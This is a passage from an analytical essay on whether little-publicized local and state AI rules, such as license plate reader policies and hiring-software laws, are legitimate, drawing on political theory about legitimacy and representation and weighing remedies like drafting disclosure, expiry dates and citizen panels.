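Encode's donation to the sponsor of Utah's AI bill doesn't meet the test for capture because the bill failed and policy did not shift. Fathom's idea of independent verification did become law in California. If one of Fathom's donors stood to profit from verification, the group would look more like a trade association than a charity. There is no public evidence of that, but outsiders can't rule it out without knowing who the donors are.

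The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes how advocates could help industry without meaning to. It borrows the story of Baptists and bootleggers, who both supported bans on selling alcohol, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers for profit. In this account, advocacy groups persuade legislators to see a new technology mainly as a danger, and industry lobbyists then shape the rules.

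The multistate AI bills partly fit this account. R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work* notes that Workday endorsed the effort and that the bills waived their requirements when there was "sufficient human review". Consumer groups said that an employee rubber-stamping the software's output would qualify. R Street criticized the Future of Privacy Forum, the nonprofit that organized the legislators' meetings and called itself a "neutral facilitator". But free-market groups also disliked the bills, Virginia's governor vetoed one, and the Texas sponsor dropped most of his original provisions. Even if the Forum had captured these lawmakers, it had gained little from doing so by the spring of 2025.

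### Evidence that would settle disputed cases

Dated drafts are the most useful evidence because they show when a phrase appeared or disappeared. Calendars and emails can show who met the drafter between drafts. For Colorado, the working group's drafts and minutes could show whether consumer advocates gave up the impact assessments for something they wanted more, or whether the assessments had been dropped before bargaining began. For San Diego, emails between the police and council offices might show who proposed each of the 2024 exemptions and whether anyone suggested annual reports instead.

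Colorado's current rulemaking will leave a better record than its working group did. The state's Department of Law issued draft rules in October 2026 to carry out the new AI law. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the draft included "constructive revisions" in response to earlier comments. The Chamber still wanted a narrower test for when software "materially influences" a decision, and at least 12 months before companies had to comply. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules in their comments on the same draft.

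Once the final rules are out, a researcher could list every change each side requested and check which ones the department made. The Chamber's praise is weak evidence of influence by itself, since a lobbying group has reason to tell its members that lobbying works. A department's reply to a comment is also weak evidence. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

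Comparing bills that a company did and didn't lobby on could help separate its influence from other causes of changes to the text. Suppose legislators narrowed the definition of a decision tool in 12 of 40 bills that a company lobbied on, and in 3 of 40 similar bills that it didn't. That gap would suggest influence, but companies tend to lobby on bills that might pass, and legislators revise those more anyway. A better test would compare clauses within the same bill to see whether those the company complained about changed more than the others.

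Workday said it had not lobbied in Illinois or Rhode Island, so the matching bills there offer a small test of its influence. Emails could show whether their sponsors copied another state's bill or received Workday's draft.

Outsiders may not be able to learn why Lexipol writes its AI rules the way it does, but its customers are public agencies. Records requests to a few dozen departments could show whether police chiefs usually weaken the rules, strengthen them or accept them unread.

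## Is an AI rule legitimate if few people knew about it?

Most residents may never hear of an AI rule their city adopts, even if no company distorted it. The rule is *legitimate* if they still have good reason to accept its authority. Legitimacy is separate from quality, so a bad ordinance can be legitimate if a council passes it openly, and a sensible rule can lack legitimacy if the person who imposed it had no right to.

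Social scientists often treat legitimacy as a matter of what people believe. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defines it as a widespread belief among people subject to power that those in power use it rightfully. By that definition, a rule nobody has heard of is neither legitimate nor illegitimate, because people form a belief only once they find out about it. Good performance may not win them over by then. Abiri points out that social media gave people far more ways to publish and organize, yet many still objected that a handful of companies made the rules. Similarly, police credited Flock's cameras with solving crimes, but cities dropped them anyway.

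### Input, throughput and output

Philosophers disagree about whether legitimacy depends on how officials reach a decision, how good the decision is, or both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*. Political scientists who study the European Union separate these considerations. Fritz Scharpf distinguished *input legitimacy*, which comes from people's say in making a rule, from *output legitimacy*, which comes from how well the rule solves problems. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added *throughput legitimacy*, which comes from the process between the two and depends on whether officials work efficiently, answer for their decisions, let people see what they are doing and listen to organized groups.

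Suppose a city writes a use policy for license plate readers. The policy has input legitimacy if residents could influence it through elections or by pressing their council members. It has throughput legitimacy if the police published a draft, explained their reasons and answered objections. It has output legitimacy if the cameras help police find stolen cars without leading them to stop innocent drivers.

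A rule can do well on one standard and badly on another. A small police department that adopts Lexipol's manual may get better rules than it could write itself, but residents had no say in those rules and can't see why the company chose them. The insurance commissioners' bulletin on AI does well on throughput because it went through three public drafts, but few policyholders knew it existed.

Scharpf thought the EU had to rely mainly on results for its legitimacy, because Europeans lacked the shared identity that a common democracy needs. Cities have less reason to do so, since they already hold elections. Open procedure can't replace those elections. In *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (2019), Schmidt calls throughput (the quality of the governing process) indispensable but no substitute for input (citizens' participation) or output (results). For example, New York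 City took comments on two drafts of its hiring rule, but labor unions barely took part.

### The argument against quiet rulemaking

The strongest reason to doubt rules that few people knew about concerns input. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A binding rule has authority only if the people who live under it consented to it or could control those who made it.
2. People who didn't know about a rule neither consented to it nor controlled its makers.
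3. Few people know about most city and state AI rules.
4. Most of these rules therefore lack authority.

Few people do seem to know about most AI rules, though the evidence is indirect. The other two premises are much easier to dispute.

If every rule needed the consent of the people it binds, almost no law would be legitimate. Hardly anyone has read their city's building code, yet few people think this frees them from it. Saying that residents silently consent by staying in the city stretches the meaning of consent. Saward (2016), in *Fragments of equality in representative politics*, follows the philosopher A. John Simmons in holding that people must give their acceptance intentionally and voluntarily. Nobody can intentionally accept a rule they have never heard of. Defenders of little-known rules would do better to argue that voters had enough control than that they consented.

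The premise is also vague about who "lives under" a rule. New York's hiring law binds employers, who knew about it and lobbied over it. It requires nothing of job applicants, but the software it regulates can keep them from being hired. The people whose control over AI rules matters most are often those a system watches, ranks or rejects, and they are usually less organized than the police departments and companies that have to comply.

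### What voters delegate

A good defense of statutes and ordinances that few people noticed is that voters elect people to decide for them, including on matters that never came up in the campaign. A council member who votes on a police software ordinance is doing the job voters gave her, even if none of them has thought about the software.

The fact that voters elect their officials is a weaker defense of contracts and internal policies than of laws those officials pass themselves. In many cities, voters elect a council, the council hires a city manager, the manager appoints a police chief, and the chief signs a contract that lets a vendor change the software at will. Each step can be legitimate if the person above can see what the person below is doing and overrule it. In Mountain View, outside agencies searched the city's license plate data without the police department's knowledge, so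 even the chief did not know enough to exercise control on voters' behalf.

Legislators also seem to delegate more when few people are watching. Lavertu studied significant federal statutes from 1947 to 1992 and found that, by one measure, those on low-attention issues had 48% more provisions delegating decisions to agencies than those on high-attention issues. These statutes are old and federal, but if states behave the same way, the AI rules that voters follow least are also the most likely to be left to unelected staff.

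### Fear of what voters might learn

Officials may also behave well because they worry about what inattentive voters could find out. The political scientist V. O. Key used the term *latent opinion* for views that don't show up in polls but could emerge later and matter a great deal. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, gives the example of President Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would vote him out if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls showed no deep commitment to Vietnam, but Kennedy acted as if it existed, and Zaller thinks he may well have been right.

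R. Douglas Arnold, who studied Congress, worked out how this could give inattentive citizens control. *Oversight, Accountability, and Constituency Ignorance* (Clinton and Tessin, 2008) summarizes his theory as having four conditions. Lawmakers must want reelection. Constituents must care about outcomes, such as clean water, and be able to form views on the policies that affect them. Constituents must also be able to judge lawmakers' records. Finally, activists must have a reason to watch lawmakers and raise the alarm.

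Suppose a council member thinks a camera contract has a one-in-ten chance of becoming a scandal, which would lose her 3,000 votes. Her expected loss from supporting it is 300 votes. If her support would win a police union endorsement worth 200 votes, she is better off opposing the contract, even though nobody is paying attention. If the chance of a scandal is only one in 20, the expected loss falls to 150 votes and she is better off supporting it.

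Secrecy therefore weakens control even when the public isn't looking, because a nondisclosure agreement or a confidential error rate makes it less likely that anyone will find out. Arnold thought the kind of harm also matters. People were more likely to notice a policy's effects, he argued, if the effects were large, came soon and fell on people near one another, and if someone was ready to complain loudly. A license plate reader outside a recreation center is in the neighborhood it affects, and volunteers are mapping it. Hiring software rejects people one at a time, in different places, and usually without an explanation.

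Clinton and Tessin tested whether challengers and interest groups alert voters when a representative votes against local opinion. During the 2000 campaign, they asked nearly 13,000 people how they would have voted on impeaching President Clinton and on normal trade relations with China, and whether they knew how their own representative had voted. If the alerts were working, people whose representative had gone against local opinion should have known more about the vote, but they knew hardly any more than others. Strong challengers were no more likely to run in those districts, and televised campaign ads hardly mentioned either vote.

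These are only two votes, and with an average of 32 respondents per district, the researchers could measure local opinion only roughly. They also acknowledge that they set a high standard, since a challenger may have had better issues to run on. Still, the result is discouraging for AI rules, because if challengers made so little use of an impeachment vote, few are likely to campaign on the definition of an automated decision tool.

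State legislators don't seem to expect much public scrutiny. In the Niskanen Center's *Can state politicians be held accountable to the public?* (2023), the political scientist Steven Rogers cites a survey in which only 15% of legislators thought voters knew whom to blame for policies they disliked. This doesn't contradict Zaller's example, because politicians can fear public attention even if it is rare. Lavertu also found signs that lawmakers think ahead and delegate less when they expect the public to pay attention after a law passes.

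Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, uses the term anticipatory representation for officials acting on a guess about voters' future opinions. It doesn't meet the usual test of accountability, which is whether officials kept their promises. She proposes judging it largely by the quality of discussion between officials and the public. A council member who guesses that residents won't mind a camera contract would do well by Mansbridge's standard if she described the contract to them and asked whether they minded, and badly if she put it on the consent calendar.

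### Correcting a rule later

Voters who missed a state legislature's decision often have little chance to punish it at the next election. Rogers found that from 2001 to 2020, about 35% of state legislators in single-member districts had no opponent in either the primary or the general election. About 11% of voters could name their state representative, and 75% of those he surveyed couldn't name anything their legislator had done. His earlier study, *Electoral Accountability for State Legislative Roll Calls and Ideological Representation* (2017), found no compelling evidence that elections hold most state legislators accountable for unpopular votes.

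Chris Warshaw, who appeared on the same Niskanen Center podcast, is more optimistic. He and Devin Caughey found that state policy has become more responsive to public opinion, partly because elections change who is in power and partly because officials follow opinion between elections. Both findings can be right, because a state's policy can follow its voters in a liberal or conservative direction overall while a single clause in an AI bill passes without voters noticing.

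Matsusaka (2025) found that legislators voted with majority opinion 66% of the time on laws that opponents had challenged by referendum, compared with about 50% if they had voted at random. He thinks 66% probably understates agreement on laws in general, since people challenge the ones they dislike. But someone had noticed these laws, so the figure is weak evidence about laws that few people knew about. The prospect of reelection probably motivates legislators to some extent. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, warns that term limits may lead them to shirk their duties when they can't run again.

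Pressure between elections can work faster. San Diego's council ended its plate reader program less than a year after renewing it, and many other places canceled contracts without waiting for an election. But such pressure usually needs publicity to work. Culpepper argues that voters influence governments only when governments think voters are paying attention, and that voters pay attention mainly through the media. Rogers says the number of reporters covering statehouses has fallen by more than a third since 2000.

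Some harm also can't be undone. A city that cancels a camera contract can't retrieve plate data that outside agencies have already used. A person turned down by biased software may have taken another job, or lost an apartment, before anyone changes the rule. Abiri recommends giving people an accessible way to challenge decisions that affect them, with an impartial review. People could then appeal when they first learn that a rule affects them, which for AI is often long after a council or legislature adopted it.

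### What happens without the rule

When a city rejects an AI rule because few people knew about it, other rules or private decisions take its place. If a city strikes down a little-noticed use policy for police software, officers may follow the vendor's standard terms or decide for themselves, and residents had no say in those either. If New York had never passed its hiring law, employers would have decided on their own whether to check their software for bias. Requiring wide public knowledge before a government acts would therefore protect existing arrangements.

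This reply means only that doing nothing needs a justification too, not that a quiet rule is legitimate. A critic could add that government coercion needs a better justification than a private company's choices. That is a reasonable objection to a quiet law that fines employers, but it favors an ordinance that limits police cameras, because there the government does the watching.

The argument against quiet rulemaking seems partly right but too strong. Residents don't need to know about a rule for it to have authority, but they do need a realistic way to find out about it, a way to object, and officials who can change it. A published ordinance that nobody read can meet these conditions, but a platform setting that the police chief didn't know about fails them, even if the city formally owns the data.

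### Who speaks for the people who weren't there

When residents are absent, interest groups often claim to speak for them. Saward calls this a *representative claim*, a claim to stand for other people or to know their interests. Elected officials also make such claims, with a strong basis because every voter's ballot counted equally. In a city with 20% turnout, a candidate who wins 55% of the vote has the support of only 11% of eligible voters. But the 80% who didn't vote had the same right to do so, and Saward thinks election winners can reasonably claim to represent people even when turnout is low.

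*The Economist* once asked of the charity that campaigns on behalf of the world's poor, "Who elected Oxfam?" Montanaro, a political theorist, discusses this question and argues that unelected groups like Oxfam can still count as representatives. For Saward, that depends on whether the people a group claims to speak for accept the claim, and whether they can do so freely, with other views available and room to disagree.

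Unelected groups are useful where elections leave people out. Immigrants who can't vote have a large stake in who can search license plate data, and San Diego's coalition spoke for some of them. A company doesn't need anyone's permission to argue for its own interests. But when it says what workers or small businesses want, it makes a representative claim, and legislators can ask how it knows.

Theda Skocpol, a Harvard political scientist, explains why many advocacy groups would struggle to answer this question. In The American Prospect (2004), she writes that the number of national associations in the United States grew from about 6,000 in 1960 to 23,000 in 1990, while the large membership federations declined. Those federations had needed many volunteers to run local chapters. In 1955, the 20 largest gave leadership roles to an estimated 3% to 5% of American adults. Many newer groups have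 professional staff, foundation grants and supporters who mainly send checks, so their leaders end up "doing things for their fellow citizens, rather than with them".

In another essay in The American Prospect, Skocpol quotes research explaining that supporters who join by mail are appealing because they "contribute without 'meddling'". Saward's test depends on members being able to meddle. If a union's leaders back a workplace AI bill that members dislike, the members can object at a meeting or vote for someone else. A group funded by philanthropists can lose touch with the people it speaks for without losing money.

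Organizations often use polls as a substitute for members. Fathom's poll shows some sympathy for independent verification, but it is weak evidence that people accept Fathom as their representative, since most respondents probably hadn't heard the case against the idea.

Older membership groups are not a simple model to copy. Skocpol points out that they usually excluded people by race and sex, and she accepts that professional groups can speak for vulnerable people who would otherwise have no voice. Rejected job applicants don't know one another and are unlikely to form a federation with local chapters.

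Wilker's *Who is the Relevant Audience?* examines who judges, in Saward's theory, whether a claim to represent others is good. That audience could be the people a group claims to represent, the whole electorate, or the officials who decide whom to invite. In quiet politics it is usually the officials. Colorado's governor accepted a consumer advocate as a voice for consumers by putting him on the working group chosen to rewrite the state's AI law, but consumers had little opportunity to accept or reject him.

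Where people can't freely judge a group's claim to represent them, Saward suggests favoring groups that are working to make such judgment possible. He has authoritarian countries in mind, but the idea is also useful for a city council that few people follow. The ACLU publishes its model surveillance ordinance, which would give residents more chances to disagree, including with the ACLU. Workday's model bill was labeled confidential, so workers had no chance to say whether it suited them. A group that doesn't disclose its donors also makes its claim harder to judge, whatever it campaigns for. At best, a group that passes this test earns a hearing from officials, who still make the decision.

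### What could be done

Most proposed remedies serve one standard of legitimacy better than the others, and none is free.

| Remedy | Standard it mainly serves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing who drafted a bill | Throughput | Disputes over how much help counts as drafting |
| Public votes on technology purchases | Input and throughput | Delay, and staff time spent on reports |
| Expiry dates | Input, from later voters | Repeated reviews, and useful protections that may lapse |
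| More legislative staff | Output | Salaries |
| City elections on the national election day | Input | Local issues compete with national ones |
| Randomly chosen citizen panels | Input and throughput | Organizers, experts and several days of each member's time |

Almost none of the evidence on whether they work comes from AI rules.

### Disclosing who drafted a bill

Hertel-Fernandez, who studied ALEC's model bills, told the Harvard Political Review (*Ghostwriting the Government*) that it was "worrisome that citizens don't know where their legislators are getting their ideas". Abiri also treats being able to see who wrote a rule as part of what lets people recognize it as legitimate.

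The best evidence that disclosure matters is a 2011 investigation of more than 800 leaked ALEC model policies, published by the campaign ALEC Exposed and the magazine *The Nation*. ALEC Exposed says it has since persuaded over 115 organizations to stop supporting ALEC. But ALEC still has model bills, now including some on AI, so exposure seems to have affected its supporters more than its methods. A routine label on each bill would also attract far less attention than a leak.

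California comes closer to routine disclosure. Its committee analyses list a bill's supporters and opponents, and often name an outside sponsor. Outside groups still sponsor many bills there, but a reporter can find out who was involved without a confidential source.

A disclosure rule that relied on legislators would miss many model bills, since many sponsors don't know they have introduced one. It would be better to require the group that supplies a draft to file it publicly with the group's name and the date. That would also help researchers trace individual definitions to their source. A lobbyist could still avoid the rule by suggesting wording over the phone.

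Some critics want fewer model bills, even if they are labeled. David Armiak of ALEC Exposed told the Harvard Political Review that politicians should write bills with their constituents. That is hard for a politician with one part-time aide, and a labeled template is probably more realistic for a town that needs an AI policy next month.

### Public votes and expiry dates

A public vote makes elected officials responsible for a purchase, but it doesn't guarantee that they think about it. Oakland's committee took under two minutes to accept money for a surveillance hub in 2010. The surveillance ordinances discussed earlier worked better when departments also had to publish reports and a board had time to read them. The ordinances rarely stopped a purchase, but they led to conditions and later reversals. San Diego's cost at least a manager's salary and caused many months of waiting.

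A law or contract with an expiry date ends unless officials renew it, which helps when the public learns something after the original decision. Congress put an expiry date on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the National Security Agency used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The date alone changed little, and lawmakers renewed the section several times. But Edward Snowden revealed the program in 2013, so when the section came up for renewal in 2015, lawmakers had to make a decision while the public was paying attention. They ended the bulk collection, and in 2020 they let the section lapse.

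Expiry dates also change who benefits from inaction. Austin's plate reader program ended when the city manager withdrew the renewal, even though its opponents didn't seem to have the votes to cancel it. They only needed the council not to renew it. If a law that protects people from surveillance has an expiry date, inaction helps the police and the vendor instead. So it makes more sense to put expiry dates on permission to use a technology than on the rules that limit it.

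Too many expiry dates can turn reviews into a formality. If the 54 police technologies that San Diego approved in 2025 each needed renewal every two years, the council would face an average of 27 votes a year for one department. In the 1970s and early 1980s, dozens of states adopted "sunset" laws that ended agencies unless legislators renewed them. Some states later repealed or suspended those laws, partly because the reviews took so much work. A city could use short terms for tools that identify or track people and longer ones for the rest.

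### Staff and election dates

Hertel-Fernandez recommends more staff, better pay and longer sessions for state legislators. He concedes that some would still use ALEC's bills, "but the difference is that at least they will have a choice". His evidence is a correlation he found between low policy capacity and reliance on ALEC.

A state with 150 legislators could hire a policy aide for each of them at $100,000 per aide a year. That would cost $15 million a year, or $2.50 per person in a state of six million. Few people campaign for this, perhaps because each resident would benefit only slightly. More staff would mainly improve the quality of rules. It would do little for public input, since voters would know no more about an AI bill than before.

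Moving city elections to the national election day brings many more people to the polls, with little measured effect on city policy. One old objection is that national contests would draw attention away from local ones. New Jersey moved its state elections to odd years in the 1940s, when Governor Alfred Driscoll argued that they shouldn't be "overshadowed by a national contest for the presidency". Rogers found that the separation hasn't achieved much. In New Jersey surveys going back to the 1970s, approval of the president was still the best predictor of a state legislative vote after the voter's party. City elections could differ, since many have no party labels, but an odd-year date doesn't guarantee that voters will focus on local issues.

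### Randomly chosen citizen panels

A citizen panel works somewhat like a jury. Organizers draw residents at random, often adjusting for age, sex and neighborhood, and pay them to study a question, hear from several sides and write recommendations. In a city of 100,000, a panel of 25 would include one resident in 4,000. That is fewer people than speak at a heated council meeting, but not all of them would be there because they already had a strong opinion or a product to sell.

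Oregon has used panels of about two dozen voters to review statewide ballot measures. Each panel spent several days questioning both campaigns and wrote a short statement, which the state printed in its voters' pamphlet. Researchers found that people who read the statement knew more about the measure. A local panel on a license plate reader contract would have to persuade a council instead of informing voters, because the contract isn't on the ballot. Councils can ignore such advice, as they sometimes ignore privacy boards.

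In 2004, a larger panel of 160 people in British Columbia recommended a new provincial voting system. Nearly 58% of voters backed the proposal in a referendum the next year, just short of the 60% the government required. Most voters evidently found the panel's work persuasive or at least acceptable, and the final decision was still made by referendum.

A panel's members are unelected, so Saward's question about acceptance applies to them too. Their advantage over an advocacy group is that every resident on the list had a similar chance of being selected. But some people refuse, and those who accept may have more free time or more interest in politics. The organizers also choose the question and the experts. If a police department asks a panel how to use facial recognition and invites only the vendor to explain it, the panel may never discuss whether to use it.

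Paying 25 panelists $200 a day for five days would cost $25,000, not counting staff and experts. A city couldn't do that for every software subscription, some of which might cost less than the panel. It would be more practical to hold one panel on a general rule, such as when police may use AI to identify people, and apply its recommendations to many purchases.
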